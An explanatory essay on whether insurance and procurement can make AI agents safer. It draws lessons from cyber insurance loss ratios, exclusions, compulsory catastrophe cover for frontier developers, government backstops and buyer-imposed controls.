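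Cyber insurance has done well financially. The usual measure is the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurance Day's *Cyber 'more profitable than other lines'* reports a median of 33% for the cyber portfolios in one international study, compared with 58% for the same companies' non-life business overall. But results vary widely between insurers. Trout's figures for American insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies show that the worst 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017.

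A low loss ratio doesn't show that an insurer has made its clients safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million and pays $50 million in claims, a ratio of 50%. It can reduce the ratio to 40% without preventing any attacks, either by raising prices by a quarter or by excluding $10 million of the claims.

An insurer can also drop its riskiest clients. Carrier Management (2024) describes a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that removing the worst 20% of companies from a portfolio could cut the loss ratio by 16.35%, for example from 50% to about 42%. Criminals could still attack the companies that lost their cover. The study also helps explain why insurers rely on crude measures. When companies were ranked only by outside scans of their computer systems, the worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the best fifth. Adding facts such as revenue and industry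 raised this to 6.93 times.

Researchers have to follow the same clients over time to tell whether an insurer makes its clients safer or only chooses safer ones. Trout cites an American study that did this for drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, but they also became 30% safer once the monitoring started. An AI insurer could do the same by measuring an agent's failure rate on the same kinds of requests before and after imposing a condition.

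Schwarcz and Wolff mainly examine how insurers assess and price their clients, so their evidence shows that the incentives were weak more clearly than it shows how many breaches insurers prevented. Insurers eventually made multi-factor authentication a common requirement. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have done this earlier, which might have reduced the surge in ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays. But insurers were competing hard for customers, and an underwriter who insists on a safeguard can lose business to one who doesn't.

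The surge doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic for it and thinks cyber insurers are otherwise good at pricing. Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge began in 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

Insurers may again be under pressure to relax their terms. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* describes insurers cutting prices while claims take a growing share of premiums.

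### What carries over to AI agents

AI changes even faster than cyber risk. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long when a one-year policy comes up for renewal.

Claims are also scarce. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that companies don't have to report most AI failures, and that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that AI helped to write the malicious code. It also predicts that brokers and clients will press insurers to keep assessments light, as they did in cyber insurance. Insurers have a further reason to limit the cover they sell because the market is concentrated in three model suppliers, and an insurer with little at stake has no strong reason to send engineers.

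In other ways AI may be easier to insure. Cyber insurers face criminals who adapt to each new defence, while many AI failures are accidents. Before selling a policy, an insurer can also test a refund agent on 3,000 requests and count the mistakes. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers have guaranteed the performance of narrow AI systems for years, but doubt that this will work for the broader risks that worry safety advocates. The refund agent is a narrow system, but a general assistant with access to a company's email, bank account and source code would be harder to insure.

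Insurers may also find it easier to share AI data. Trout and colleagues note that a record of how often an agent invents facts doesn't help an attacker or identify a customer. They want insurers to pool such records, and reinsurers to press for minimum safeguards across the market. A common minimum would prevent insurers from competing by asking for less. For example, if every insurer required software that blocks refunds above the approved limit, the retailer could not avoid it by changing insurers.

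### What companies do when cover disappears

An exclusion removes insurance cover without changing what an AI agent is permitted to do, but some observers expect exclusions to stop companies from using AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Its main example is from 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

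The sanctions worked because ports turned away uninsured ships, but nobody checks the retailer's insurance before its agent pays a refund. CSIS says that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they are insured, so exclusions may restrain companies that sell agents more than companies that use them internally.

The largest developers have kept operating with far less insurance than they might need. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at roughly $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Smaller companies may be more cautious. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors. But those leaders were worried about the errors themselves, and most AI losses still fell under older policies that didn't mention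 AI. A better test would compare similar companies before and after renewal, and check whether those with a new exclusion were more likely than those without one to reduce what their agents could do.

An exclusion could make a company more careful by removing moral hazard, but only if the company has read the exclusion and can pay for its mistakes. If it can't pay, the people its agent harms go uncompensated.

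### Losses too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would prevent it. The safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm a year but saves the company only $10 million, 1% of the $1 billion it could lose. According to a Noema article on AI liability, a company past the point of bankruptcy "has no further reason to care" about causing still more harm.

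Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. If the developer had to carry $2 billion of cover at a premium equal to the expected claims, the premium would be $20 million. A safeguard that removed the risk would save the developer $30 million, less than its $50 million cost. The developer would break even on the safeguard only if the required cover reached $4 billion and the insurer recognised the safeguard and cut the premium.

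Trout proposes requiring the few companies at the frontier of AI to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer it owns, because a captive would be unlikely to challenge its owner. Trout prefers this to requiring perhaps $100 million of general cover from thousands of companies, because that would encourage insurers to collect premiums and wait for claims.

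Few insurers would volunteer to cover the developers. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a policy of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Private insurers would probably not offer cover much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they refused, threaten to make insurers cover them jointly.

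A mutual would have access to the developers' experts, and its members would gain from sharing safety research. But it would spread risk among only a handful of companies, and a flaw shared by their models could cause losses for all of them. Its members might also prefer weak standards. Where the law holds a company liable only for falling below normal practice, Trout warns that an insurer with a monopoly can save money by keeping the standard of normal practice low. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, removes that incentive. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and could gain from a larger market, though it did not fund the research.

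A mandate also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without it, since a developer that owes its victims nothing has no liability to insure. The Noema article suggests punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. To deter a catastrophe, a court would have to award them after a smaller accident, while the company could still pay.

Some disasters would cost more than any private fund could pay. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to cover some AI catastrophes with losses below about $50 billion and almost none with larger losses. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents. Private insurance would pay first, and the government would help with losses too large for the market.

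A government backstop can bring moral hazard back, because developers may take more risks if taxpayers will cover the losses. The danger is greatest if everyone pays the same fee. Trout gives the example of an American fund for oil spills, financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel, which charges careful and careless companies at the same rate. A government could charge riskier AI developers more, but like private insurers, it would have difficulty telling which ones they are. Insurers have been fairly good at pricing known dangers, but neither they nor governments foresaw the attacks of 11 September 2001.

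Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests directly. They admit that regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards. Trout sees a risk that private regulation will crowd out public regulation, and CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not accountable to voters. Mandatory incident reports would be useful under either approach, because insurers and regulators both need to know what has gone wrong.

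### Whether buyers change products

A buyer can influence a product more directly than an insurer can, by refusing to pay for an agent that has no approval step. Once a supplier has built the step for a large customer, the supplier can offer it to everyone else at little extra cost. A retailer that pays $60,000 a year has less influence and may have to choose from the controls suppliers already offer.

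Even a very large buyer can struggle to impose its terms, as two recent American disputes show. GSA dropped the sweeping licence in its draft clause before the final version, and Anthropic lost its federal business rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. Both disputes were about who would control the use of AI, so they provide little evidence about whether procurement makes products safer. The final GSA clause is too recent to judge. A fair test would be whether suppliers' audit trails and stop controls improved after it took effect, and whether private customers got the improvements too.

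The summaries that federal agencies publish of their waivers for high-impact AI will provide another test of whether the rules limit systems according to how far they can be trusted. The rules are working this way if most waivers go to systems that did well in testing. If waivers go instead to projects that are running late, suppliers will learn that they can ignore the rules.
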